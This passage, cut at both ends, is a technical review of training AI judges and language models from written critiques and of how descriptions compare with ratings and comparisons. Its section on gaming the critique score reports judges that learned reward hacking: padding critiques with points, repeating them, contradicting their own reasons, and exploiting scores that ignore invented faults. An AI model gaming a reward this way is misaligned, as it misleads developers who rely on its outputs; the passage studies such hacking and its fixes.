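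Rubrics are also used when all eight of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, because the rewards are then all 0 and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH picks one of the critiques and prompts the judge to revise it using the rubric and the labels, but without revealing the preferred response. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the original critique, and training treats it as if the judge had written it without help. A revision that scores 0.67 gets a reward of 1.33, which raises the group's average to 0.17, so training strongly favours it over the other seven critiques.

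Li and colleagues compared their method with others on two judges. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Outcome reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH was about three points better than the outcome reward on both judges. The two earlier methods were hardly better than the outcome reward and sometimes worse, despite the gains reported in their own papers. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RC-GRPO, which could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while most of the others used all 60,000. It did well to come so close with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF used all 60,000, but its own paper used more than twice as many pairs and three times as many critiques. Even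 so, its benefit may depend more on the choice of judge and data than that paper suggests.

The researchers then removed parts of EnGRICH to find out what each contributed. The results for the larger judge are below. As before, a critique counts as poor if its core arguments don't overlap enough with the human ones.

| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with poor critiques |
|---|---|---|
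| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No revisions | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No process reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Process reward and revisions only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator stops learning after the 12,000 critiques | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The process reward mainly improved the critiques. More surprisingly, neither version in the last two rows was more accurate than the outcome reward alone (67.4%). Nearly all of this judge's improvement in accuracy depended on extending the rubrics to pairs without human critiques. On the smaller judge, the same two versions were 1.3 and 0.3 points better than the outcome reward.

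Human critiques still improved the judges. Li and colleagues varied the number of critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the preferences the same, and accuracy and critique quality both rose with the number. Even 3,000 critiques helped. The human critiques probably give the rubric generator a good starting point, and the much larger set of plain preferences then adapts it to other kinds of task. The judges are still far from reproducing human reasons. On pairs that every compared judge got right, the larger judge's reasons had an average F1 of only 0.19 against the human checklist.

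Language models trained with EnGRICH's judge also did best in the researchers' tests. For example, one model followed strict formatting instructions in 87.1% of prompts, compared with 84.8% before training and 83.7% after training with the outcome-only judge.

### Gaming the critique score

A score based on human critiques is still a reward, so a judge can learn to raise it without improving its critiques. Researchers saw this happen in three ways:

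- **Listing everything.** RM-NLHF at first rewarded recall alone. The judge learned to write an excessive number of points so that some would match, and its accuracy fell. Switching to F1 made unmatched points costly.
- **Repeating itself.** Late in long training runs, the judge began repeating identical points. Its critiques became extremely long and the process reward rose, while the outcome reward fell. GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition first and gives such critiques a score of zero.
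- **Ignoring its own reasons.** When the researchers behind *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the two rewards removed the incentive to do so.

They also anticipated a fourth trick, in which one broad reason such as "B is less accurate" matches several items on the human checklist. Matching the reasons one to one prevents this.

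The newer scores still let a judge add some wrong reasons without penalty, a weakness that RM-NLHF had to fix. Average precision doesn't penalise reasons that come after the last match. In the earlier example, a judge with a score of 0.42 could add ten more reasons to the end of its list without lowering its score, and any that matched would raise it. EnGRICH's score has a similar gap because it is based only on the keypoints in the rubric. A critique that covers all five keypoints and then invents a sixth fault still gets full marks.

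EnGRICH's judges showed no sign of exploiting this. Their critiques were about as long as those from other methods, and they also did better on a separate measure that does penalise extra claims. But the main runs lasted only one pass through the data, and the repetition in RM-NLHF appeared late in longer training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking. A developer planning a longer run should track critique length and the number of separate claims, and stop if the process reward rises while accuracy on held-out pairs falls.

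### Relying on another model to read the critiques

In all four methods, a language model interprets the human critique before it affects the judge. GPT-5 mini extracts the arguments for RM-NLHF, Gemini 3 Pro merges the evaluators' comments for R-Align, and Qwen3.7-Max writes the reference rubrics for EnGRICH. Often a different model does the scoring during training, because using the stronger model would cost too much. R-Align uses GPT-OSS-120B, which matched Gemini 3 Pro's decisions on HelpSteer3 with an F1 of 0.84.

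Few of the checks on these models involved people. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's decisions with human ones on 53 critiques and found an F1 of 0.90. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a manual inspection of 93 of the checklists found them faithful to the original feedback. The paper also tested the matching with two language models, and their scores were nearly identical. The results therefore probably don't depend on which of the two did the matching, but both could be making the same mistakes. Li and colleagues tested their verifier against labels from GPT-5.5.

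Even if critiques are compared accurately with the references, the references may be incomplete, because a response can have several real faults and evaluators may mention only some of them. If the judge finds a serious error that all three evaluators missed, RM-NLHF counts it as an unmatched argument, and R-Align may reject the whole critique. Lai and colleagues accept that this could happen but consider it a minor problem in practice, because the strongest models had low rates of wrong reasons and so must mostly agree with the references. Since Gemini 3 Pro both wrote those references and decided what agreed with them, the low rates could also mean that strong language models resemble one another.

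People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, so some of the human critiques used as references may not explain the preferences they accompany. These methods would still train the judge to repeat those critiques. Critiques from one group of evaluators may also be a poor guide to what other people want. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* warns that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not transfer to regions or cultures with different preferences.

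Developers can test for both errors by having people read a sample of the trained judge's critiques alongside the original responses, without showing them the reference critique. The sample should include critiques that the scoring model rejected, because any with valid but unexpected reasons would be among them.

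## Learning from critiques without a reward model

A judge trained with RM-NLHF or EnGRICH may write an excellent critique, but a model trained by that judge receives only a score. A chatbot that recommends bleach for a wool carpet would learn only that its answer was bad, and would have to find a better one by trial and error. The alternative is to show the chatbot the critique, let it revise the answer, and train it on the revision.

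Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. One round of training could go like this:

1. Response: the model answers, "Scrub the stain with bleach and hot water."
2. Critique: a reviewer writes, "Bleach damages wool, and scrubbing spreads the stain."
3. Revision: the model receives the question, its answer and the critique, and writes several new answers. One is "Blot the stain, then dab it with cold water and mild detergent." Another is "Blot the stain, then apply diluted bleach."
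4. Filter: a person, a program or another model rejects the second revision, which still recommends bleach.
5. Training: the model learns to give the first revision in reply to the original question.

The last step leaves out the critique because the next person who asks about a stained carpet won't supply one. The simplest method for this step is fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each word in the chosen revision. Ling and Fidler also trained their captioning system on corrected text, but people wrote the corrections.

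### Human critiques of summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called this loop imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A version of GPT-3 wrote 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and hired annotators described the most important fault in each summary in their own words. The model then wrote five revisions of each summary and estimated how likely each revision was to have addressed the feedback. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions with the highest estimates.

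The annotators also wrote summaries of their own and compared pairs of machine-written ones, so the researchers could try several kinds of training with the same people's work. Evaluators then judged each system's summaries against the human ones:

| Training | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the first summaries) | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
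| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, then picking the best of 64 outputs with a reward model | 50.8% |

Training on revisions scored 2.4 points higher than training on human summaries, but that difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance. More than half of the gain over the original model also appeared after fine-tuning on summaries that nobody had critiqued. The largest improvement came from adding a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons, although it was measured in a separate evaluation.

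Only 57% of the chosen revisions addressed the critique's main point, compared with 31% of revisions that the model wrote without seeing the critique. The filter was also weak. The revision it selected beat a random one 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

Smaller models could hardly use feedback. When Scheurer and colleagues told models to remove particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. Models of that smaller size can now revise well enough to learn from critiques, but some gain much more than others.

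### Critiques for problems the model can't solve

Later methods make revision part of reinforcement learning, usually using machine-written critiques. As with the judges, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training problems. When told only that its answers were wrong, the model corrected 7% of these problems. With step-by-step critiques from another model, it corrected 55%.

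Their method therefore adds critiques and revisions whenever every first attempt fails. It adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first, and gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. If eight first attempts fail and one added revision succeeds, the average reward is 1/9, so the revision's reward is 0.89 above average and each failure's is 0.11 below. The method also gives more weight to words in the revision that the model would seldom have chosen by itself.

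The researchers used 4,000 maths problems with known answers, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques. Average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning reached 47.1%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 35.2% for fine-tuning on correct revisions. Not all of the 5.9-point gain over GRPO came from language. When the researchers added their changes one at a time, removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point added 1.5 points, training on a random revision added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the extra weighting added 3.1. These individual gains depend on the order of the changes, since the weighting has nothing to act on without revisions. A fairer test of what the critiques contributed is to compare them with critiques that gave only a verdict of right or wrong. Average accuracy with those was 44.6%, so the detail added about 2.5 points.

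Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, also wait until all eight attempts at a problem have failed. GPT-4o then writes one note for the whole group, with the main mistake and steps for fixing it. The model makes eight new attempts with the note in view, and receives another note if those fail as well. The update depends on how many of the new attempts are right:

- Some: GRPO compares the right ones with the wrong ones.
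- All: the rewards are equal again, so a separate loss pairs the new successes with the earlier failures and trains the model to favour the successes.
- None after two notes: the model skips the problem.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 4,000 maths problems raised its average accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 42.8% for Critique-GRPO in the same experiment. Without the second kind of update, accuracy was 4.3 points lower on one maths test and 2.6 points lower on another. Training also took more computation than GRPO because of the extra attempts.

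Li and colleagues' definition allows a person to write the notes, but language models wrote them in the main experiments. A person writing them would have to be available throughout training, because the notes concern attempts the model has just made. ILF is easier to staff, since annotators can write all their critiques before training starts.

### Getting the first answer right

A model can get better at using critiques without getting better at answering unaided. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with critiques from a model about 30 times larger. When they simply rewarded both the first answer and the revision, 35% of the smaller model's first answers to one kind of logic puzzle were correct, compared with 37% after training without critiques. On another puzzle, though, the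 same approach raised first-answer accuracy from 13% to 95%.

The first solution trains the model to give the revision in reply to the original question, as ILF does, but the model also learns from unsuccessful revisions. Each revision's reward is compared with the average reward for the first answers. If two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are, each revision's reward of 1 is 0.75 above that average. Comparing the revisions only with one another would teach the model nothing, because their rewards are all the same. With this solution, the model got 80% of the first puzzles right.

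The second solution, RLTF-FM, also trains the model to predict the critique, and it reached 88%. On a standard set of maths problems, the two methods scored 55% and 57%, compared with 53% for GRPO, so the puzzle results overstate the methods' advantage. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, their first method did worse on both puzzles and mathematics.

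### Rescoring the original answer

The model doesn't have to write a revision to learn from a critique. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), it reads the feedback and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token, meaning a word or part of a word, of its original answer. The training signal for a token is

signal = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

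If the remark about wool lowers the probability of "bleach" from 0.6 to 0.03, the signal for that word is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. A word whose probability stays the same has a signal of 0. Training can therefore correct "bleach" without changing the advice around it, whereas GRPO would apply the same penalty to every word.

This method, called SDPO, reached 48.8% accuracy on 131 programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 42.7% for fine-tuning on successful revisions. The feedback was generated automatically and consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where the model had already solved the problem, its own correct solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the error messages and test results, and 48.3% with the correct solutions added. A model that can't work out what an error message implies will train itself on bad corrections. SDPO's advantage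 over GRPO was smaller for smaller models, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the method to text from real people. They took 14,000 chatbot conversations and used the users' follow-up messages, about 50,000 in all, as the feedback. If a user had asked for "yes" or "no" and complained about getting a sentence, training lowered the probability of the extra words. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test. For instance, the rate at which a judge preferred its answers rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on that measure but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding prompts.

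This is the best recent evidence that ordinary people's remarks can train a model without a reward model. The gains are modest, but the feedback cost nothing to collect. Many follow-up messages are instructions ("make it shorter") rather than descriptions, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's tastes, but the users were simulated.

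The form of a critique can matter as much as its content. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a small study, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a larger model critique maths solutions by copying out the correct steps word for word and rewriting the wrong one. A model trained on this feedback averaged 35.8% on 30 test problems, compared with 30.6% for one given a reference solution and 19.7% for one trained with GRPO. These are the best scores from several points in training, so they are somewhat inflated. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the training signal for the correct steps turned negative, because their wording was no longer in the model's context. Few people would copy out the correct steps before fixing the wrong one, so a developer would probably need software to put human critiques into this form.

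### How good the critiques have to be

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four of these methods and varied who wrote the feedback. GRPO, which uses no written feedback, scored 61.2% on the same tests.

| Feedback written by | SDPO | RLTF-FM | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| A copy of the model before training | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
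| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With the weakest critic, three of the four methods did worse than training without critiques. SDPO barely improved even with critiques from GPT-4o, so its success with programming errors doesn't carry over to written advice about mathematics. MulFeRL performed best throughout, though its own designers ran the comparison.

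The table doesn't include human critics, and it isn't clear where they would rank. A mathematician with plenty of time might write better feedback than GPT-4o, while an annotator tired from hundreds of problems might write worse feedback than the smallest model. Machine critics can also have information that a person may lack. In Kara and Ersoy's study, for example, the critic had access to the reference solution.

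### What a reward model still offers

A revision preserves the fact that bleach damages wool, which a score would discard. But the training doesn't produce a separate function that can score other answers. The developer therefore has no reward model to use for picking the best of 64 summaries, as Scheurer and colleagues did, or to test on held-out preferences to find out what it has learned. Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL also need a way to check the revised answers, which is easy in mathematics and much harder for a short story.

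For tasks of that kind, Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, kept the reward model and used written feedback to improve it. They trained one model to write stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. A reward model about as strong as the model being trained scored the work, and a version of Claude Opus, acting as the expert, periodically reviewed new samples. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce those reviews. Because the expert was a model, this study involved no human feedback either.

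The benchmark was a model trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. With the fine-tuned reward model, the story writer achieved about 80% of the benchmark's improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The planner achieved all of it with 10 times fewer. Adding the expert's guidance to the reward model's prompt took fewer resources but recovered only about 35% of the improvement on either task. For the planner, this was no better than using the reward model without guidance.

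The written comments in the reviews made the reward model harder to exploit. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the scores alone, within 200 steps of every update the learner began to earn higher rewards while its stories got worse. A reward model trained on reviews without scores did as well as one trained on both. Even the version of the story fine-tuning method that needed the fewest reviews started with 3,000 long ones and added 1,500 at each update, which would be a lot of work for human experts. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

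### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on who can supply the critiques and whether anything can check the revisions:

- With a few thousand human critiques and no automatic checker, use ILF. It is worth collecting comparisons from the same annotators, because a reward model can then choose among the trained model's outputs.
- For maths or code that the model keeps getting wrong, use MulFeRL or Critique-GRPO with a strong model as the critic.
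- For error messages or logs of real conversations, use SDPO, provided the model is capable enough to learn from them.
- For work that only an expert can judge, and where the developer will need to score many more outputs later, use the feedback to train a reward model as Ye and Benton did.

A developer can run a small trial to see whether revision is likely to work. The model revises a hundred responses twice, once with a critique and once without, and people judge which revision is better. In the ILF study, evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 59% of the time when the model had no critique and 64% of the time when it had one, so most of the improvement came from asking the model to try again.

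## How descriptions compare with ratings and comparisons

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has half an hour to give feedback and needs 12 seconds for a rating, 20 for a comparison and 45 for a description. The designer can collect 150 ratings, 90 comparisons or 40 descriptions. Which set is most useful depends on how much information each answer contains, how often it is wrong and how widely it applies.

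### The most one answer can carry

One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so an answer chosen from n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits.

| Answer | Options | Most it can carry | Most in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 bit | 90 bits |
| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.3 bits | 498 bits |
| Description in the mushroom game | 30 | 4.9 bits | 196 bits |

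This count favors ratings, but it uses maximums, and real answers carry much less information. A rating carries 3.3 bits only if the owner uses all ten grades equally often. An owner who gives a 7 half the time, and a 6 or an 8 a quarter of the time each, provides 1.5 bits per rating. Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many grades to use when rating clips of simulated robots. These people chose between 4 and 12 grades, and some gave a particular grade to only one clip. Mistakes also reduce the information. If one comparison in ten is wrong at random, a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits.

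The maximum information a description can carry depends on how many descriptions are on the menu. The designer could raise it to 6.6 bits by offering 100, but if most were irrelevant, the owner would have nothing more to tell the robot. A remark in the owner's own words has no fixed maximum.

How much a learner gets from feedback also depends on who chooses the topic. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) explain that a learner choosing its own two-way questions can't expect more than one bit from each, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. Suppose one answer would rule out three quarters of the possibilities and the other would rule out the rest. The first carries 2 bits but comes up a quarter of the time, and the second carries 0.4, so the average is 0.8. A teacher who knows the truth can pick a pair for which the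 more informative answer is correct. In simulation, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner asking its own questions.

That teacher was still giving comparisons, so some of the value of a description may come from the person's freedom to choose the topic rather than from the words. But people who choose the topic can use their turn on something the learner already knows. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they lost part of their advantage. Mirenzi and Admoni then had the learner show each teacher a comparison that corrected the teacher's idea of what the learner knew. In a study with 101 people, these hints brought the learner's final estimate closer to the true reward than teaching without them did.

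Bits also don't measure whether the learner's beliefs move towards the truth. Mirenzi and Admoni separate the two in a formula for the improvement from one answer:

improvement = (share ruled out / share kept) × (old average agreement − average agreement of the share ruled out)

Agreement here is how closely a possible reward function matches the person's real one. Suppose a robot considers four reward functions equally likely, with agreements of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, for an average of 0.25. Any answer that rules out two of them carries one bit, but the effects differ:

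| Reward functions left | Bits | New average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 and −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

In the first row, the formula gives (0.5/0.5) × (0.25 − (−0.25)) = 0.5. The answer in the second row is true but unhelpful, and the answer in the third must be a mistake, because it rules out the real reward function. A false description that ruled out even more would leave the robot confident in the wrong reward function. Comparing forms of feedback therefore requires training a system on each.

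### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz and colleagues did this for six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments had bodies that had to run, walk, hop or swim, one had a robot arm, and three had a car in traffic.

The researchers first trained expert agents on each environment's true reward and saved copies at different stages of training. Running these copies produced a mixture of clumsy and skilled behaviour, from which the researchers took 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. Software then produced all the feedback:

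| Feedback | How the software produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of segment returns into ten equal intervals, graded 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return and skipped near-ties |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert and preferred its behaviour to random behaviour |
| Correction | Ran an expert from the segment's starting point and kept the result if it was better |
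| Description | Gave a group of similar states and actions its average true reward |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred whichever of two such groups had the higher average reward |

To make the groups, the software joined each state and its action into one list of numbers and applied k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns every item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. The software made 10,000 clusters to match the number of segments. The segments contained up to 500,000 steps in total, so a cluster held about 50 on average. Each description consisted of a cluster's average state, action and reward.

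Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used it to train a new agent and measured that agent's true reward. They repeated the process with five datasets and five random seeds.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

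The ranking may depend on having thousands of labels. When the researchers reduced the number, comparisons stayed relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less so. However, they removed descriptions at random from the original 10,000 instead of making fewer, broader clusters, so some kinds of behaviour lost their descriptions. A person with time for only 100 descriptions would probably choose broader ones, so the result doesn't establish that comparisons are better when labels are few.

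### Errors in the feedback

Metz and colleagues imitated human mistakes by adding random noise to the rewards behind the feedback. The noise moved ratings up or down, gave descriptions the wrong number, and flipped comparisons if it reversed the order of the two returns. Descriptions were the most robust, and reward models trained on them stayed closer to the true reward than those trained on ratings or comparisons. Noise in the descriptions greatly changed the trained agents' performance in only one environment, Swimmer, where performance improved. Moderate noise sometimes helped with corrections as well. The researchers suggest that it kept the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments.

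These errors harm descriptions less than human errors would. The software drew a separate error for every cluster, so if it scored one group of wet-carpet states too high, it probably scored a neighbouring group too low, and the reward model could average out the difference. An owner who wrongly believes that the mop damages the carpet will make the same mistake about every wet-carpet state, so more labels from that owner won't correct it. The noise also did comparisons little harm, since it mostly flipped pairs that were nearly equal. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate errors such as misclicks, which can affect even an obvious choice.

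### Accurate reward models and good agents

Most of the reward models closely followed the true reward on recorded behaviour not used in training, except those trained on demonstrations or corrections. But this accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the trained agents would perform. In Ant, the models' scores correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents were mediocre. In Humanoid, agents came close to the experts even though the correlation was low, particularly with demonstrations.

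The recordings contain only behaviour that the saved agents produced. A new agent can find other behaviour, to which a previously accurate reward model may give absurd scores, as happened with the spinning robot arm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues. Conversely, a reward model trained on demonstrations may rank ordinary movements strangely but still give its highest reward to moving like an expert, which is enough to train the agent. A comparison of feedback types that tests only the reward models, and not the agents trained with them, can therefore favour the wrong type.

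### Combining feedback types

If different forms of feedback have different weaknesses, a designer might get the best results from using several. Metz and colleagues put the six reward models' scores on a common scale and tried two ways of combining them. One was a plain average. The other gave more weight to models that were more certain, with each weight equal to 1 divided by the model's standard deviation. (Each reward model contained several partly overlapping networks, and the standard deviation measured how much their predictions differed.)

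Suppose the model trained on descriptions predicts a reward of +2 for a state, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the one trained on ratings predicts −1, with a standard deviation of 2. The weights are the inverses of the standard deviations, 2 and 0.5, so the combined reward is (2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / 2.5 = 1.4. A plain average would be 0.5.

Combining all six types of feedback worked as well as the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. On Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. A likely reason is that a model's networks can agree even when the feedback is wrong. If every description contains the same mistake, all the networks can learn it.

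Choosing feedback types carefully looked more promising. In an earlier trial on a version of HalfCheetah, corrections were the least useful type, and every pair of types that excluded them gave better agents than either type alone. Leaving corrections out of groups of three also helped. The trial covered only one task, with four training runs per combination, so it is a reason to try two or three complementary types, but not to prefer any particular pair.

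### What the simulated descriptions were

Descriptions did well in this experiment largely because of how the software generated them. Each simulated description reveals the true reward for one kind of moment almost directly, whereas a rating reduces up to 50 moments to one of ten grades.

For example, suppose a 50-step cleaning run loses 2 points for every step with the wet mop on carpet and scores 0 otherwise. Its possible returns run from −100 to 0, so each grade covers 10 points. A run with six bad steps returns −12 and a run with ten returns −20, but both get a 9, and the grade doesn't show which steps were bad. The simulated description assigns −2 directly to the wet-carpet states, which leaves very little for the reward model to learn.

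Descriptive preferences can be compared more fairly with ordinary comparisons, because both carry at most one bit per label, come from the true reward and train the model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Descriptive preferences still generally produced better agents, so their advantage can't depend on the extra detail in a number. The advantage probably comes from judging two kinds of moment instead of two long segments, which shows the model which moments the reward belongs to. Clustering may also have helped by spreading the labels across the recorded behaviour, whereas the segments were chosen at random.

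No person supplied any of this feedback, and it's hard to see how anyone could have supplied the descriptions. Each cluster specifies every joint angle, speed and motor command, and its average may be a position that the robot never took. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult, and they name human feedback as the next step in their summary of the project.

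People don't always agree with the true reward, which is a further problem with using it as a stand-in for human judgement. *Residual Reward Models* describes a small labelling study in which five volunteers saw each segment's return on screen. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. Yuan and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found high disagreement between simulated and human labels. In the work by Kharyal and colleagues, people often gave different grades to clips with similar returns.

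Despite that disagreement, agents trained on the human ratings in that last study did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. There is no equivalent result for descriptions.

The 2025 experiment therefore shows that a standard reward model can learn very well from accurate scores for thousands of narrowly defined situations, and that independent random errors do little harm. This is a good reason to build tools for collecting judgements about parts of behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that people can provide those scores or that a sentence is better than a comparison. *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a bachelor's thesis (Makarov, 2024), compared ratings, plain comparisons and comparisons that include a strength of preference, but it also used simulated feedback and left out descriptions.

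Simulation remains common in this field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

### How long people take

Studies with real people show that the time per answer depends at least as much on the material as on the form of feedback. In the user study of *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), choosing between two options took an average of 2.8 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), comparing two long AI responses took 419 seconds, about 150 times as long, although either answer can convey at most one bit.

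Annotators must have spent most of those 419 seconds reading a difficult question and two long answers, so asking them for reasons as well adds little time. When annotators in the same study also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, with the option of adding a comment, the average rose by 9%, to 455 seconds. They marked about ten passages per pair, probably while reading, since 36 extra seconds would hardly be enough to do it afterwards.

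The relative increase in time is larger when the material is quick to judge. Adding the same 36 seconds to a 2.8-second choice would make it almost 14 times as long, and the designer could collect about 13 more comparisons in that time. Asking about every feature can also slow people down, as it did in the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues.

A remark can be quicker than a comparison if the person has less to watch, as in the robot-arm study from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Nine of the ten participants considered typed remarks time-efficient, but only one considered comparisons so. However, the time per remark varied more, depending on what the robot had done, and the remarks were closer to instructions than to descriptions.

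Designers should measure the whole session, because quick answers can still add up to a long one. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot. They took 27 seconds to answer each query and only 9 to try out a behaviour of their own choice. But they tried so many behaviours that they spent 654 seconds in total on exploring and 415 on answering queries.

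### How tiring the work is

Giving feedback takes effort as well as time for people who find it difficult to speak, type or click. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive kitchen robot should behave. The participants watched videos and gave their preferences about the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

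| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with a list of settings | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free remarks | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Comparisons of every possible pair | 30 min, the limit | About 41 of 153 |

People reported a lower workload for free remarks than for comparisons on every measure, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Free remarks took two minutes longer than the questionnaire but felt less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free remarks than for the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one person who had just finished the exhausting comparisons.

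The study made comparisons look more laborious than they need to be, because it required participants to compare every pair. A system that chose the most informative pairs would need fewer. The participants approved of the robot settings that the software derived from their remarks, and three occupational therapists judged the settings safe. But nobody compared the robot's resulting behaviour with what the other two methods would have produced. The study therefore provides evidence about how much effort each method takes, but not about which one best captures a person's wishes.

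Giving ratings doesn't have to be tiring. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 after giving their ratings. They had no other form of feedback to compare the ratings with.

### Whether the extra detail improves the result

In CH-Wang's study, an 8-billion-parameter language model used each annotator's marks to rewrite its own response, one disliked passage at a time. The model then learned in training to prefer each version to the one before it. Human judges compared the trained model with others on 40 new prompts. Its Elo score was 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons, which means it would beat that model about 73% of the time.

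The real gap could be much smaller, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The method also had more training pairs, 1,303 against 277, although a version limited to 277 pairs still scored 1620. A more serious weakness is that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewriting without the human marks. Scheurer and colleagues had found that simply asking a model to revise its summary produced much of the improvement, and the same could be true here. The result supports collecting marked passages and using them for revision, but it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

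Agreement between annotators also can't establish how good the reasons were. Four annotators agreed moderately about which response was better and hardly at all about which passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that people weren't trying to list every fault, so one person's omission doesn't mean disagreement. That is plausible, but a designer who collects one description per response should expect it to be incomplete.

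Language also did better on quality in the robot-arm study. Over the whole session, people rated the behaviour the robot learned from their remarks higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Their ratings dropped from the fifth remark to the tenth, but this may just reflect the small number of participants.

An equal-time experiment would be more convincing. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a useful design, although it tested two comparison tools and no descriptions. Participants used each tool for 21 minutes, in seven three-minute rounds. Policies trained on feedback from the tool for comparing groups of behaviours had an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the tool for comparing pairs. The group tool did better in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, a result at least that favourable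 to the group tool would occur about 17% of the time, so even a well-designed study needs more than ten sessions.

### Running a fair test

A designer can compare forms of feedback on their own task as follows:

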